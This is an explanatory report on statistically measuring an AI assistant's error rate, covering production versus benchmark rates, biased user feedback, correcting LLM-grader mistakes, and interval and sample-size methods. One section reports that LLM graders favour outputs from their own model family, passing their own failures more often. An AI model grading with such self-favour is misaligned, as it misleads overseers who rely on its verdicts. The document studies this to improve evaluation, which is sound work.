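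Keller and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty and each language model's ability. It gives narrower intervals but requires more assumptions. It can also be used to identify where the uncertainty comes from. The language models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning problems, one about simple tables and one about formal logic. Results on the table problems varied more from question to question, while results on the logic problems varied more between attempts at the same question. An evaluator with money for extra tests should probably spend it on more questions for the table set and more repeats for the logic set.

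Generalized accuracy is still not a production error rate, because it covers only questions similar to those in the benchmark, which tend to be complete and clearly worded. Users of the medicines assistant misspell drug names, forget to mention that they are pregnant and ask three things at once. Even with a perfect estimate of accuracy on exam questions, the company would not know how often the assistant fails on these messages.

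### Deliberately hard cases

People are not very good at predicting which questions will be hard for a model. On GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of difficult science questions, NIST found that the writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for language models. Real failures are a better guide. OpenAI's Production Benchmarks use challenging examples from production, built around cases in which its existing models did not yet respond ideally. OpenAI then measures the share of a new model's responses that its safety policies permit.

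As with its hard factuality prompts, OpenAI warns in the GPT-6 Astra system card that the error rates on these benchmarks "are not representative of average production traffic". OpenAI also tests the model without the released product's additional safeguards, so the error rates should be even further above what users encounter.

Williams and colleagues publish the two kinds of rate for an earlier model, GPT-5.4. These are some of their results:

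| Type of disallowed content | Unsafe responses to challenging prompts | Unsafe responses per 100,000 in production |
|---|---|---|
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 |

No single factor converts the test rates into production rates. The test rate is about 1,200 times the production rate for violence but only about 60 times for sexual content, which was much more common than violence in production. Extremism and non-violent wrongdoing never appeared in the test but did occur in real conversations. Like the dosage stratum, a set of hard cases deliberately over-represents difficult conversations. Unlike with the stratum, nobody knows each conversation's chance of being included, so nobody can calculate the weights that would correct for this.

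Hard cases are useful because they produce failures to study. At the rates in the table, 1,000 challenging prompts about violence would yield about 169 unsafe responses, while finding as many in random traffic would take about 1.2 million messages. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) still favours targeted tests for rare but severe risks. OpenAI did not expect its random samples to measure anything rarer than once in 200,000 messages.

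A ranking of models on hard cases may not hold in ordinary use. Williams and colleagues found 13 cases in which a type of unsafe response became at least 1.5 times more or less common in production from one model to the next. Tests with challenging prompts had correctly predicted the direction of the change in only 7 of them. Three of the six failures were for extremism, where every model had scored 0%, so the test could not predict a change in either direction.

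### Conversations that users flagged

OpenAI tests GPT-6 Astra's factual accuracy on ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models flagged a factual error. It measures whether the new response contains any factual error and whether it repeats the flagged one. These results can differ because a model may avoid the flagged error but make a new one. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures, especially at settings that leave little time for reasoning. OpenAI expects the absolute error rates to be much higher than in production because it chose conversations that are especially likely to cause errors.

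Test sets like this can exaggerate progress. Suppose an old assistant always fails on 2% of questions and a new one always fails on a different 2%. They are equally reliable, but a test on questions that the old assistant's users flagged would show the failure rate falling from 100% to 0%. How much this effect favors GPT-6 Astra depends on how many of the flagged conversations came from GPT-5.6 Sol or models with similar weaknesses.

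Users notice things that automated graders overlook. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) compared responses that a model revised with and without users' feedback. Revisions made with feedback fixed the problem significantly more often. When other language models judged the results, they frequently failed to recognise the corrected response and preferred the worse one.

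### Why a thumbs-down rate is not an error rate

Few people use feedback buttons. Nam and colleagues found ratings on only 0.6% of turns with Google's coding assistant. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), users of a tool that comments on research papers voted on 690 of 27,587 comments, or 2.5%. Such small shares are a problem mainly because dissatisfied users are more likely to respond, so whether a rating exists depends on the quality that the company is trying to measure. Statisticians call this "missing not at random", a term that Morandi and Viswanathan use in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026).

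Let p be the error rate, a the chance that a user who receives an error presses thumbs-down, and b the chance that a user who receives a sound reply does so. The thumbs-down rate is then

d = p · a + (1 − p) · b

Suppose p is 2% for the medicines assistant, a is 5% and b is 0.5%. The 200,000 bad replies produce 10,000 thumbs-down a week, and the 9.8 million sound ones produce 49,000, perhaps because users dislike being told to see a doctor. Only about one in six of these complaints concerns an error. If the error rate doubled to 4%, complaints would rise about 15%, from 59,000 to 68,000. A more prominent button that made everyone 50% more likely to press it would raise complaints by 50% with no change in quality.

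Users' willingness to complain also varies with the conversation. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving a chatbot in production, reports that the ratio of positive to negative ratings differed greatly between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. Users often waited for the final answer to give a thumbs-up, rather than giving one to a clarifying question. If the same pattern held for the medicines assistant, it would get few thumbs-up for asking how much a child weighs before suggesting a dose.

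Serious errors may be under-reported. In user tests for *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), some participants who saw a potentially harmful response ignored the thumbs buttons and looked for another way to report it. Other users may not notice the error at all. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions received a thumbs-up more often than usual. A user who is told the wrong drug dose in a confident, friendly answer may well give it a thumbs-up too.

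Morandi and Viswanathan try to correct for these biases by grouping conversations by topic and weighting each topic's ratings by its share of all traffic. The simplest version works only if, within a topic, users are equally likely to rate good and bad replies, which is unlikely. In simulations, the plain average of user ratings missed the true quality by 25 to 43 percentage points. A more elaborate version that used rough knowledge of how readily users give each kind of rating was off by 4 to 13 points. Without that knowledge, their corrections were off by 22 to 33 points.

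Under the formula, the medicines assistant's 59,000 complaints fit an error rate of 2% if 5% of users who receive an error complain, but they also fit a rate of 6% if only 2% do. To find out which rate is right, the company needs to check some replies that nobody complained about. If it picks them at random, it can estimate the error rate directly. Pinterest collects both user reports and random checks, and Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between confirmed user reports and the measured share of views that went to violating content.

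The medicines company therefore reviews its thumbs-down replies separately and leaves them out of the 2% estimate unless they are also in the random sample. When a complaint reveals a kind of error that the written standard doesn't cover, the company adds a rule for it and has the pharmacists look for that error in the random sample.

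## Grading outputs and correcting for the grader's mistakes

The medicines company can sample 10,000 replies as easily as 1,000, but its pharmacists don't have time to read them all. A language model can grade them overnight. It will miss some errors and flag some good replies, and because good replies are far more common, flagging even a small share of them can produce more false alarms than there are real errors. The company can correct for this if it knows how often the model makes each kind of mistake.

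### Setting up the graders

The model grader receives the same material and written standard as the pharmacists. The company asks it whether a reply fits each row of the standard and treats any "yes" as a flag. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) call this rubric-based evaluation in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Other teams ask the grader for a score, or show it two replies and ask which is better. In *Who Drifted* (2026), for example, the grader gives each criterion a whole number from 0 to 4. Teams that use scores must choose a cut-off before they can count errors. Comparing two replies can't produce an error rate, because the better one may still be wrong.

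To check the grader, the company builds a calibration set of replies that both the pharmacists and the model have graded. The pharmacists don't see the model's grades, which might sway them. The calculations below treat the pharmacists' final verdict as the truth, even though experts sometimes disagree. Suppose the set has 100 replies with errors and 500 without. The model flags 90 of the 100 replies with errors, so its sensitivity is 0.90. It leaves 490 of the 500 error-free replies unflagged, so its specificity is 0.98.

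Both terms come from medical testing, where a "positive" is usually a case of the disease. Here a positive is an error. Several papers on model graders call a correct answer positive, so their "sensitivity" is the specificity used here. Swapping the two numbers in the calculation below would give an error rate of −8%.

### Deriving the correction

Let p be the true error rate, f the share of replies that the grader flags, Se its sensitivity and Sp its specificity. The flags consist of detected errors and false alarms:

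f = p · Se + (1 − p) · (1 − Sp)

Collecting the terms in p gives f = (1 − Sp) + p · (Se + Sp − 1), and therefore

p = (f + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

The model flags 300 of the 10,000 sampled replies, or 3.0%. The corrected error rate is

(0.03 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.01 / 0.88 ≈ 1.14%

That is about 114 errors in the sample. The grader catches 102 of them and misses 12. It also flags 198 of the 9,886 sound replies, so two-thirds of its flags are false alarms even though it correctly passes 98% of sound replies.

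This grader's raw flagged rate overstates the error rate when fewer than one reply in six is wrong. Above that point, it understates the error rate because missed errors outnumber false alarms.

### How precise the corrected rate is

The figures for sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates from a limited number of labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for the variance of the corrected rate that includes this uncertainty. With n machine-graded replies, m₁ labelled errors and m₀ labelled clean replies, it is

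[ f(1 − f)/n + (1 − p)² · Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + p² · Se(1 − Se)/m₁ ] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

The square root of this variance is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the truth. In the example it is 0.73 percentage points, which is large compared with the estimate of 1.14%. About 93% of the variance comes from uncertainty in the specificity, 7% from the sample of 10,000 and almost none from uncertainty in the sensitivity. The specificity was estimated from only ten false alarms among 500 clean replies, and one more false alarm would have lowered the estimated failure rate from 1.14% to 0.91%.

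Adding human labels therefore reduces the standard error much more than adding machine grades. If the model graded all 10 million of the week's replies, the standard error would fall only from 0.73 to 0.70 points. If the pharmacists labelled 2,000 clean replies instead of 500, it would fall to 0.40.

Lee and colleagues also derive a confidence interval, with small adjustments for limited samples. For the medicines assistant it runs from 0% to 2.4%, which includes the pharmacists' earlier estimate of 2%. In simulations with a much weaker grader, 1,000 test answers and 200 human labels, their 95% intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time, while intervals based on the raw grades almost never did. The corrected intervals were also reliable on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models answered better, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

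The paper also shows how to divide a fixed number of labels between errors and clean replies. For this grader, the best split of 600 labels is about 39 errors and 561 clean replies. This split would lower the standard error only slightly, to 0.69 points, but the company would need to find far fewer errors. At an error rate of 1.14%, the pharmacists would have to read almost 9,000 random replies to find 100 errors. The company would probably take errors from complaints instead, and those may be easier or harder to detect than the ones nobody noticed.

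The formula can also return a negative error rate if the grader flags fewer replies in the sample than its estimated false-alarm rate predicts for an error-free system. If the true false-alarm rate is 2%, about one calibration set in 20 would contain at least 16 false alarms instead of the expected 10, and with 16 the formula gives −0.2%. The interval of Lee and colleagues sensibly stops at zero, but reporting the estimate as "0%" would suggest that the assistant makes no errors. The company should report the interval and label more clean replies. If the estimate stays negative, the calibration replies are probably harder to grade than ordinary ones. This problem gets worse as errors become rarer.

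The correction divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, known as Youden's J, so it also becomes unstable when J is near zero. A grader that flagged replies at random would have a J of 0. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) recommends publishing J with a confidence interval. The medicines grader's J is 0.88, which is good, but its estimate is still imprecise because errors are so rare.

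### Is the grader worth using?

The pharmacists could skip the calibration set and use their 600 labels on random replies to estimate the error rate directly. The standard error would be 0.43 points, well below 0.73. Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected model grader beats this direct estimate. At an error rate of 1.14%, a grader with equal sensitivity and specificity would need both to exceed about 98.9%. The requirement is less strict when about half the outputs are wrong, but none of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena met it, though GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

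Prediction-powered inference combines the two sources of evidence without estimating sensitivity or specificity. The pharmacists label a random sample of replies, and the company measures how far the grader's flagged rate is from the true error rate in that sample. It then subtracts the difference from the flagged rate in the larger set:

p = f − (f_h − p_h)

In the human-labelled sample, f_h is the flagged rate and p_h is the error rate. Suppose the pharmacists find 8 errors in 600 replies (1.33%) and the grader flags 21 of the same replies (3.5%). The estimate is 3.0% − (3.5% − 1.33%) = 0.83%.

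A later version, PPI++, adjusts how much the grader counts:

p = p_h + λ · (f − f_h)

Setting λ to 0 removes the grader's influence, and setting it to 1 gives the same formula as before. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the value that minimises the variance, which is about 0.32 for the medicines grader. The grader flagged a slightly higher share of the 600 labelled outputs than of the larger set, so the estimate falls from the pharmacists' 1.33% to 1.17%.

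Their formulas give these standard errors for the example if the pharmacists label 600 random replies and the model grades 10,000 others:

| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity and specificity correction | 0.69 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.61 points |
| Pharmacists' labels alone | 0.43 points |
| PPI++ | 0.37 points |

The basic version is less precise than using the pharmacist labels alone because the grader disagrees with the pharmacists on 2.1% of replies, which is higher than the assistant's error rate. PPI++ avoids this by giving the grader less weight. It is as precise as about 840 pharmacist labels, so the 10,000 machine grades add as much precision as roughly 240 more labels would. Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference always has a smaller variance than the sensitivity and specificity correction, and that no method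 using the same yes-or-no grades can improve on PPI++ without further assumptions. Their proofs require the human-labelled outputs to be a random sample of the outputs under study, so a calibration set built from complaints would not meet this condition.

### Testing a rate against a limit

Sometimes a company only needs to know whether an error rate is below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this that assumes the system fails too often and approves it only if there is strong enough evidence that it doesn't. If a system's error rate is above the limit, the test is meant to approve it no more than a chosen share of the time, such as 5%.

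Their method converts the limit on true errors into a limit on flags. Suppose the medicines company promises an error rate below 2%. An assistant exactly at that limit would have a flagged rate of

0.02 + 0.88 × 0.02 = 3.76%

The observed 3.0% is lower, but the grader's error rates are uncertain, so the test subtracts a margin of 1.645 standard errors to account for sampling error in both the machine-graded sample and the calibration set. With 500 clean labels, the margin is 1.06 points. The assistant then passes only if its flagged rate is below 2.70%, so at 3.0% it fails. With 2,000 clean labels and the same specificity, the threshold rises to 3.16% and the assistant passes. If the company knew the grader's error rates exactly, the threshold would be 3.45%. Feng and colleagues call the loss of power from having to estimate these rates the "oracle gap".

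They tested the method in simulations, typically with 100 human labels and 10,000 machine grades, and on public datasets of toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe chatbot answers. It kept false approvals near 5%. It approved safe systems more often than a test that used only the human labels when the graders were good, but less often when they were poor. Tests based on prediction-powered inference usually had more power. But their method shows whether a failed approval is due to missed errors or false alarms, which helps a company choose a better grader.

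The 5% guarantee is approximate because the proof includes extra terms that shrink as the samples grow. Feng and colleagues warn that the approximation may be less accurate for rare failures. With 600 random labels, the medicines company would also have a better chance of approval with a direct test than with Feng and colleagues' test, for the same reason that the direct estimate was more precise.

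### Ruling out implausible graders

In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) accept a small bias in exchange for a more stable estimate. They use maximum likelihood to find the combination of failure rate, grader sensitivity and grader false-alarm rate that makes the observed human and machine grades most probable. With few human labels, the best fit can imply an implausibly good or bad grader, so they restrict the grader's sensitivity and false-alarm rate to ranges calculated from those labels.

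Each range is a 75% credible interval, which has a 75% probability of containing the true value given the labels and a neutral starting assumption. For the medicines grader, the false-alarm rate would have to lie between roughly 1.5% and 3%. The ranges narrow as the company collects more labels. A stratified version groups outputs by the grader's confidence and estimates rates separately for each group.

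On datasets of toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, the basic method reduced the mean squared error (the average squared distance from the truth) by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods. The stratified version reduced it by up to about 23% on the toxic comments and more than 30% on the chatbot answers, with the largest gains when labels were scarce. A 9% reduction in mean squared error makes the typical error about 5% smaller, and a 30% reduction makes it about 16% smaller. The tested systems were small or old, including a chatbot with 7 billion parameters, so the gains may differ for current systems.

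A range that misses the true value biases the estimate, and if a single wrong value is used, more data does not remove the bias. Shen and colleagues show that mistakes in the false-alarm rate matter most when failures are rare. At an error rate of 1.14%, a one-percentage-point mistake in the false-alarm rate shifts the estimate about 87 times as far as the same mistake in the sensitivity. The medicines company should therefore spend most of its effort on measuring how often the grader marks sound replies as failures.

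### Using one calibration set for several systems

Human labels are expensive, so a company may want to calibrate a grader once and reuse the calibration for every new model. Lee and colleagues show that correcting for the grader's sensitivity and specificity stays valid if the new model has a different error rate, while basic prediction-powered inference with old labels does not. But they assume that the grader is as likely to catch an error, and as likely to wrongly flag a sound output, whichever model produced it.

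Suppose the company releases an assistant that writes longer replies, and the grader's specificity on them is 0.97 instead of 0.98. If the true error rate is still 1.14%, the grader now flags 4.0% of replies. If the company corrects this figure using the old specificity, it calculates an error rate of 2.26% and concludes that the new assistant makes errors about twice as often.

Fiedler found a more severe case with real models. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. When Mistral Large graded the answers and both models shared one calibration, the corrected result put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval entirely below zero. The grader's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. PPI++ with separate labels for each model put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead, at 14.9 points. On mathematics questions, where the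 models were practically tied, the shared correction again put Gemma significantly behind, even though J did not differ significantly between the models. A check for equal J is therefore not enough to justify sharing labels.

*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) examines the same problem in agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. It cites an earlier analysis in which three graders recognised 84 to 88% of successful web tasks as successful when the record of the agent's actions was short, but only 18 to 48% when it was long. An agent that takes more steps could therefore look less capable than it is, even if its identity is hidden from the grader. The analysis does not establish that length itself causes the drop, since long tasks may also be harder to judge.

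They then simulated four agents whose records differed in this way. They gave the usual correction the exact average sensitivity and specificity from the calibration data, so a shortage of labels could not explain any mistakes. Its largest bias was still 24.5 percentage points, and its 95% intervals contained the true success rate only 1.6% of the time. It never ranked the four agents correctly in 250 attempts. The size of these failures depends on how the simulation was built, and Ameur and colleagues say the method still needs tests on real agents. But together with Fiedler's results, the simulation results are strong evidence against assuming that a grader's error rates carry over.

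Grading the same output several times does not reliably correct the grader's mistakes. If a grader is wrong more than half the time on a certain kind of long task, a majority vote of several runs will be wrong even more often. Estimating separate error rates for different kinds of task is better in principle but needs a lot of data. With 48 combinations of length, task type and tool use, even 4,800 labels left about a fifth of the new tasks in combinations with too few labels.

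Ameur and colleagues instead recommend a random human audit of each new system. A statistical model predicts the human verdict on every task, and auditors check some of the tasks, each selected with a known probability. For each audited task, the method divides the difference between the human verdict and the prediction by that probability, then uses the results to correct the average prediction. This removes the bias even if the predictions are poor. In the simulation, the largest bias fell below 0.3 points, and the intervals contained the true value about 94 to 95% of the time.

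The audit can give some tasks a higher chance of selection than others. The medicines company could have its pharmacists check 180 of the 300 flagged replies and 420 of the 9,700 unflagged ones, then weight the results as in the dosage example. With these 600 labels, the standard error would be about 0.20 points, compared with 0.37 for PPI++ on a simple random sample. Checking a larger share of the flagged replies helps because about a third of them contain errors, compared with about one in 850 of the others. The pharmacists would usually find no errors among the 420 unflagged replies, which would make the estimate look more certain than it is, since a single error there would add 0.23 points.

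### Graders that favour their own family

A model used as a grader may be more lenient with its own outputs or those of its developer's other models. For *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without knowing which model wrote which. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven models placed it. All eight models favoured their own answers, by margins from 0.32 positions for the smaller Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

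Naming the models reduced the effect by only 0.09 positions, and removing the scoring criteria left it almost unchanged. The models may be responding to a familiar style, which hiding names can't remove. The comparison uses the same answer each time, so the answer's quality can't explain the gap. But the comparison doesn't show which ranking is right, because the doctors' review is incomplete.

A grader with biased rankings also won't necessarily produce a biased error rate. On a scale of 0 to 5, the models' scores for their own answers ranged from 0.75 points below the other graders' average to 0.67 above it. GPT-5.6 Terra was at the bottom of that range but still ranked its own answers above 94% of competing answers, probably because it scores all answers strictly.

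Pombal and colleagues came closer to counting graders' errors by using tests that a program can check, such as whether code passes or a text contains no commas, so they knew the right verdict. On coding problems, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass its own failures as those of unrelated models. About 97% of its verdicts were still correct, so high overall accuracy can hide a large bias towards one system. On HealthBench, a test of health conversations, self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points relative to a panel of graders. A majority vote among five model families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

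Not every model has this bias. *Play Favorites* (2025) found it in GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but found hardly any in two older Claude models, and Llama 3 8B graded its own outputs more harshly. The medicines company should choose a grader from a different family if it can, but it still needs labels for outputs from the assistant it is measuring. A grader that passes more of its own family's errors has lower sensitivity on those outputs, and labels for another model's outputs won't show this.

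### Changing the grader midway

A new version of a grader can change the measured error rate even if the assistant stays the same. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, all five version updates changed how strict the grader was. The direction and size of the change varied, even between successive versions of the same model family. New instructions can have a similar effect. *Who Drifted* simulates an unannounced change by telling the same grader to choose the lower score when two scores seem to fit.

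*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) tested the common belief that newer graders are stricter by giving the same machine-learning research proposals to old and new versions of three open models. The new Qwen was more lenient, by about a third of a standard deviation. The new Gemma seemed stricter on a small set of specially chosen proposals, but the difference was not clear on a broader set. The new Mistral gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score but wrote a specific explanation for each one, so someone who read only the explanations might not have noticed.

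A company can adjust for a grader that has become uniformly more lenient, but if the grader now ranks outputs differently, the company has to regrade the old ones. If the grader gives nearly every output the same score, no adjustment can recover the lost information. Zhang and Yang propose running about 200 test gradings before switching graders to tell these cases apart. The tests should use the kind of material the company grades, because the Mistral version that failed on research proposals could still tell good code reviews from bad ones.

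The medicines company records the grader's version and instructions with every result. Before switching to a new version, it runs that version on its existing calibration set, which needs no new pharmacist labels, and recalculates the sensitivity and specificity. With 500 clean replies in the set, a one-percentage-point drop in specificity would add only about five false alarms, which could easily be chance. So the company also runs both versions on the same 10,000 replies and has pharmacists check a random sample of the replies that the two versions grade differently.

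## Calculating the error rate and its uncertainty

The pharmacists found errors in 20 of 1,000 randomly chosen replies, so the company estimates an error rate of 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.3% to 3.1%. The calculation assumes that the replies are independent, but replies from the same conversation or to the same question are not.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) adapts long-established statistical methods for people who test language models, many of whom had only put the highest score in bold. Miller, who works at Anthropic, recommends reporting a standard error with every score, adjusting it for related questions, comparing models question by question, and calculating beforehand how many questions a test needs. These methods assume the grades are correct, so any uncertainty about the grader is additional.

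### An interval for a proportion

The simplest interval uses the normal distribution, or bell curve:

p̂ ± 1.96 · √(p̂(1 − p̂) / n)

Here p̂ is the observed error rate, n is the number of replies and the square root is the standard error. A normal distribution has 95% of its probability within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean. For 20 errors in 1,000 replies, the standard error is 0.44 percentage points and the 95% interval runs from 1.1% to 2.9%.

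This formula works badly when errors are few, because it calculates the standard error from the observed rate. If the pharmacists find no errors, the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point. The Wilson interval instead includes every true rate that would make the observed count unsurprising, and it calculates the standard error separately for each of those rates. With z = 1.96, its limits are

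[p̂ + z²/2n ± z · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

| Errors found | Normal interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 in 100 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.7% |
| 1 in 100 | −1.0% to 3.0% | 0.2% to 5.4% |
| 20 in 1,000 | 1.1% to 2.9% | 1.3% to 3.1% |

If the true error rate is 2% and the pharmacists check 100 replies, the normal interval contains the true rate only about 87% of the time, mainly because 13% of such samples have no errors. The Wilson interval contains it about 95% of the time. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated tests of 100 questions with true accuracies spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and found that the normal formula's 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. For the 1,000 replies, the two give the same limits to one decimal place.

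### How many replies to check

Turning the normal formula round gives the sample size needed for a margin of error m:

n = 1.96² · p(1 − p) / m²

At an error rate of 2%, the company needs about 750 replies for a margin of one percentage point, 3,000 for half a point and 12,000 for a quarter of a point. At two minutes a reply, those samples would take one pharmacist about 25, 100 and 400 hours. Total traffic hardly affects the margin, so 3,000 replies would give practically the same precision if the assistant sent 100 million messages a week instead of 10 million.

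The company has to guess the error rate before it can use the formula, and a high guess is safer. If it plans for 2% and the true rate is 4%, the 3,000 replies give a margin of 0.7 percentage points instead of the planned 0.5.

*SafeLLM4SE* (Ortin, 2026) avoids the guess by adding results until the interval is narrow enough or the budget runs out. This saves money, but when errors are rare, it tends to stop early on samples that happen to contain few of them. If the company stops once the Wilson interval is two percentage points wide, it needs about 790 replies at an observed error rate of 2%. It would also stop after 189 replies without an error, which an assistant with a 2% error rate produces about once in 45 attempts. Setting a large minimum sample size reduces this problem.

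### Replies from the same conversation

Suppose the pharmacists grade 1,000 whole conversations with ten replies each. That makes 10,000 replies, but if the assistant misunderstands which medicine a user takes, several replies in that conversation may be wrong for the same reason.

The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike the results within a conversation are. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if every conversation is either entirely right or entirely wrong. With an error rate of 2% and a ρ of 0.2, a reply has about a 22% chance of being wrong if another reply in the same conversation is wrong. For conversations with m replies, the variance grows by a factor called the design effect:

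1 + (m − 1) · ρ = 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8

The 10,000 replies therefore carry as much information as about 3,600 independent ones (10,000 / 2.8). The standard error is 0.23 points, not the 0.14 that the simple formula gives. The company could get the same precision by sampling one reply from each of 3,600 conversations, though this might not save much time if the pharmacists have to read the earlier messages anyway.

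Miller gives a formula that needs no separate estimate of ρ. If s is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and s̄ is the average, then

SE² = SE²(simple) + (1/n²) · Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)

where the sum covers every ordered pair of different replies from the same conversation. Two errors in one conversation add a positive product and so increase the standard error.

Adjusting the standard error for related questions can make it much larger. DROP, a reading test, asks several questions about each passage, and for an Anthropic model the adjusted standard error was about three times the simple one. The test's 9,622 questions therefore gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. On another reading test, RACE-H, the adjustment increased the standard error by only 10%. Bowyer and colleagues found that in small tests even the adjusted intervals contain the true value less often than they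 should, and they recommend a Bayesian model of the groups instead.

The company's original 1,000 replies need no adjustment. The company drew them from 10 million, so hardly any two came from the same conversation.

### More prompts or more runs

Engineers can also send the same prompt to a system several times. Suppose an assistant fails half the time on 10% of prompts and never fails on the others, so its overall error rate is 5%. Repeating a prompt helps show whether it is in that 10%, but doesn't show how common such prompts are.

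If N prompts each get R runs, the variance of the estimated error rate is

(σ_b² + μ_w / R) / N

The first term, σ_b², is the variance in failure probability across prompts, here 0.1 × 0.5² − 0.05² = 0.0225. The second term, μ_w, is the average variance between runs of the same prompt, here 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025. Running each prompt more times shrinks only the second term, while adding prompts shrinks both.

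| Design | Replies to grade | Standard error for new prompts | Standard error for the same prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 prompts, one run each | 1,000 | 0.69 points | 0.50 points |
| 1,000 prompts, ten runs each | 10,000 | 0.50 points | 0.16 points |
| 10,000 prompts, one run each | 10,000 | 0.22 points | 0.16 points |

The two right-hand columns correspond to NIST's generalized and benchmark accuracy. For new prompts, the standard error cannot fall below 0.47 percentage points, however many times the same 1,000 prompts are run. Treating ten runs of 1,000 prompts as 10,000 independent results gives a standard error of 0.22 points, which is too small for new prompts and too large for the original ones.

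Zhou and colleagues measured both mistakes in real data, in a study of repeated code evaluation that first appeared in June 2026. When they pooled five runs of 99 programming problems, the typical interval was about half the correct width for new problems and twice the correct width for those 99. Unlimited repetition could have narrowed the interval for new problems by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the model that varied most. In the invented case the limit is 31%, because more of the variance is between runs. The study used one benchmark and a low temperature, and repetition would probably help more at higher temperatures.

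A random sample of logged replies is already efficient, since nearly every reply answers a new prompt. Repeated runs make more sense when prompts are expensive, as when a pharmacist has to write each question and its reference answer. Zhou and colleagues calculate the best number of runs as

R* = √(μ_w · c_p / (σ_b² · c_g))

where c_p is the cost of a new prompt and c_g the cost of one more run. If a prompt costs 25 times as much as a run, the invented assistant should answer each one about five times. Two or three runs are enough for a rough estimate of the two variances, which is why they suggest starting with a small pilot.

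An agent's score can vary substantially from run to run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on the same 500 software tasks. Depending on the set-up, the best and worst of the ten scores were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart, so a reported gain of two or three points from one run may be luck. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a power analysis in which detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs and a 1-point gain about 36, because halving the gain quadruples the number of runs needed.

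Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove this noise. At temperature zero, the invented assistant would fail on each of its troublesome prompts nearly always or almost never, so the measured error rate could be anywhere from 0% to 10%, while users at the normal temperature would still encounter a rate of 5%. Bjarnason and colleagues found that one agent solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero, with the same spread between runs at both temperatures. If a model answers a multiple-choice question with a single token, Miller suggests reading the probability of the correct answer directly, which removes the noise without changing the temperature.

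### NIST's mixed models

The statistical model that Keller and colleagues fitted for NIST is a generalized linear mixed model. In its simplest form, such a model sets the chance p_ij that language model j answers question i correctly through

log(p_ij / (1 − p_ij)) = a_j + d_i

where a_j is the language model's ability and d_i is how easy the question is. The model is "mixed" because it treats the abilities as fixed unknowns and the questions as random draws from a larger population.

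Suppose two language models have abilities of 2 and 3. On an average question, where d is 0, they are right 88% and 95% of the time. On a harder one, where d is −1.5, they are right 62% and 82% of the time. The same gap in ability produces a gap in accuracy of 7 percentage points on the first question and 20 on the second, which a simple average of scores would not show.

On the science benchmark GPQA-Diamond, the mixed model gave accuracies similar to those from simple averaging, and NIST used it to show that the chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 language models. The simple form above assumes that a question hard for one language model is hard for all of them, so it would poorly describe a language model that is weak in one subject. Evaluators can check some of the mixed model's assumptions against the data.

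### Passing several times in a row

A pharmacy chain that uses the assistant to answer one standard question for hundreds of customers needs it to succeed every time. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced a measure of this called pass^k, the chance that a system succeeds on all k independent attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. The similar-looking pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k attempts, which suits a programmer who can test several drafts and keep one that works.

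If a task has c successes in n runs, the estimate of pass^k for that task is

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. With four successes in five runs, six of the ten possible pairs consist of two successes, so the estimate for k = 2 is 60%. Squaring the 80% success rate would give 64%, which is slightly too high on average.

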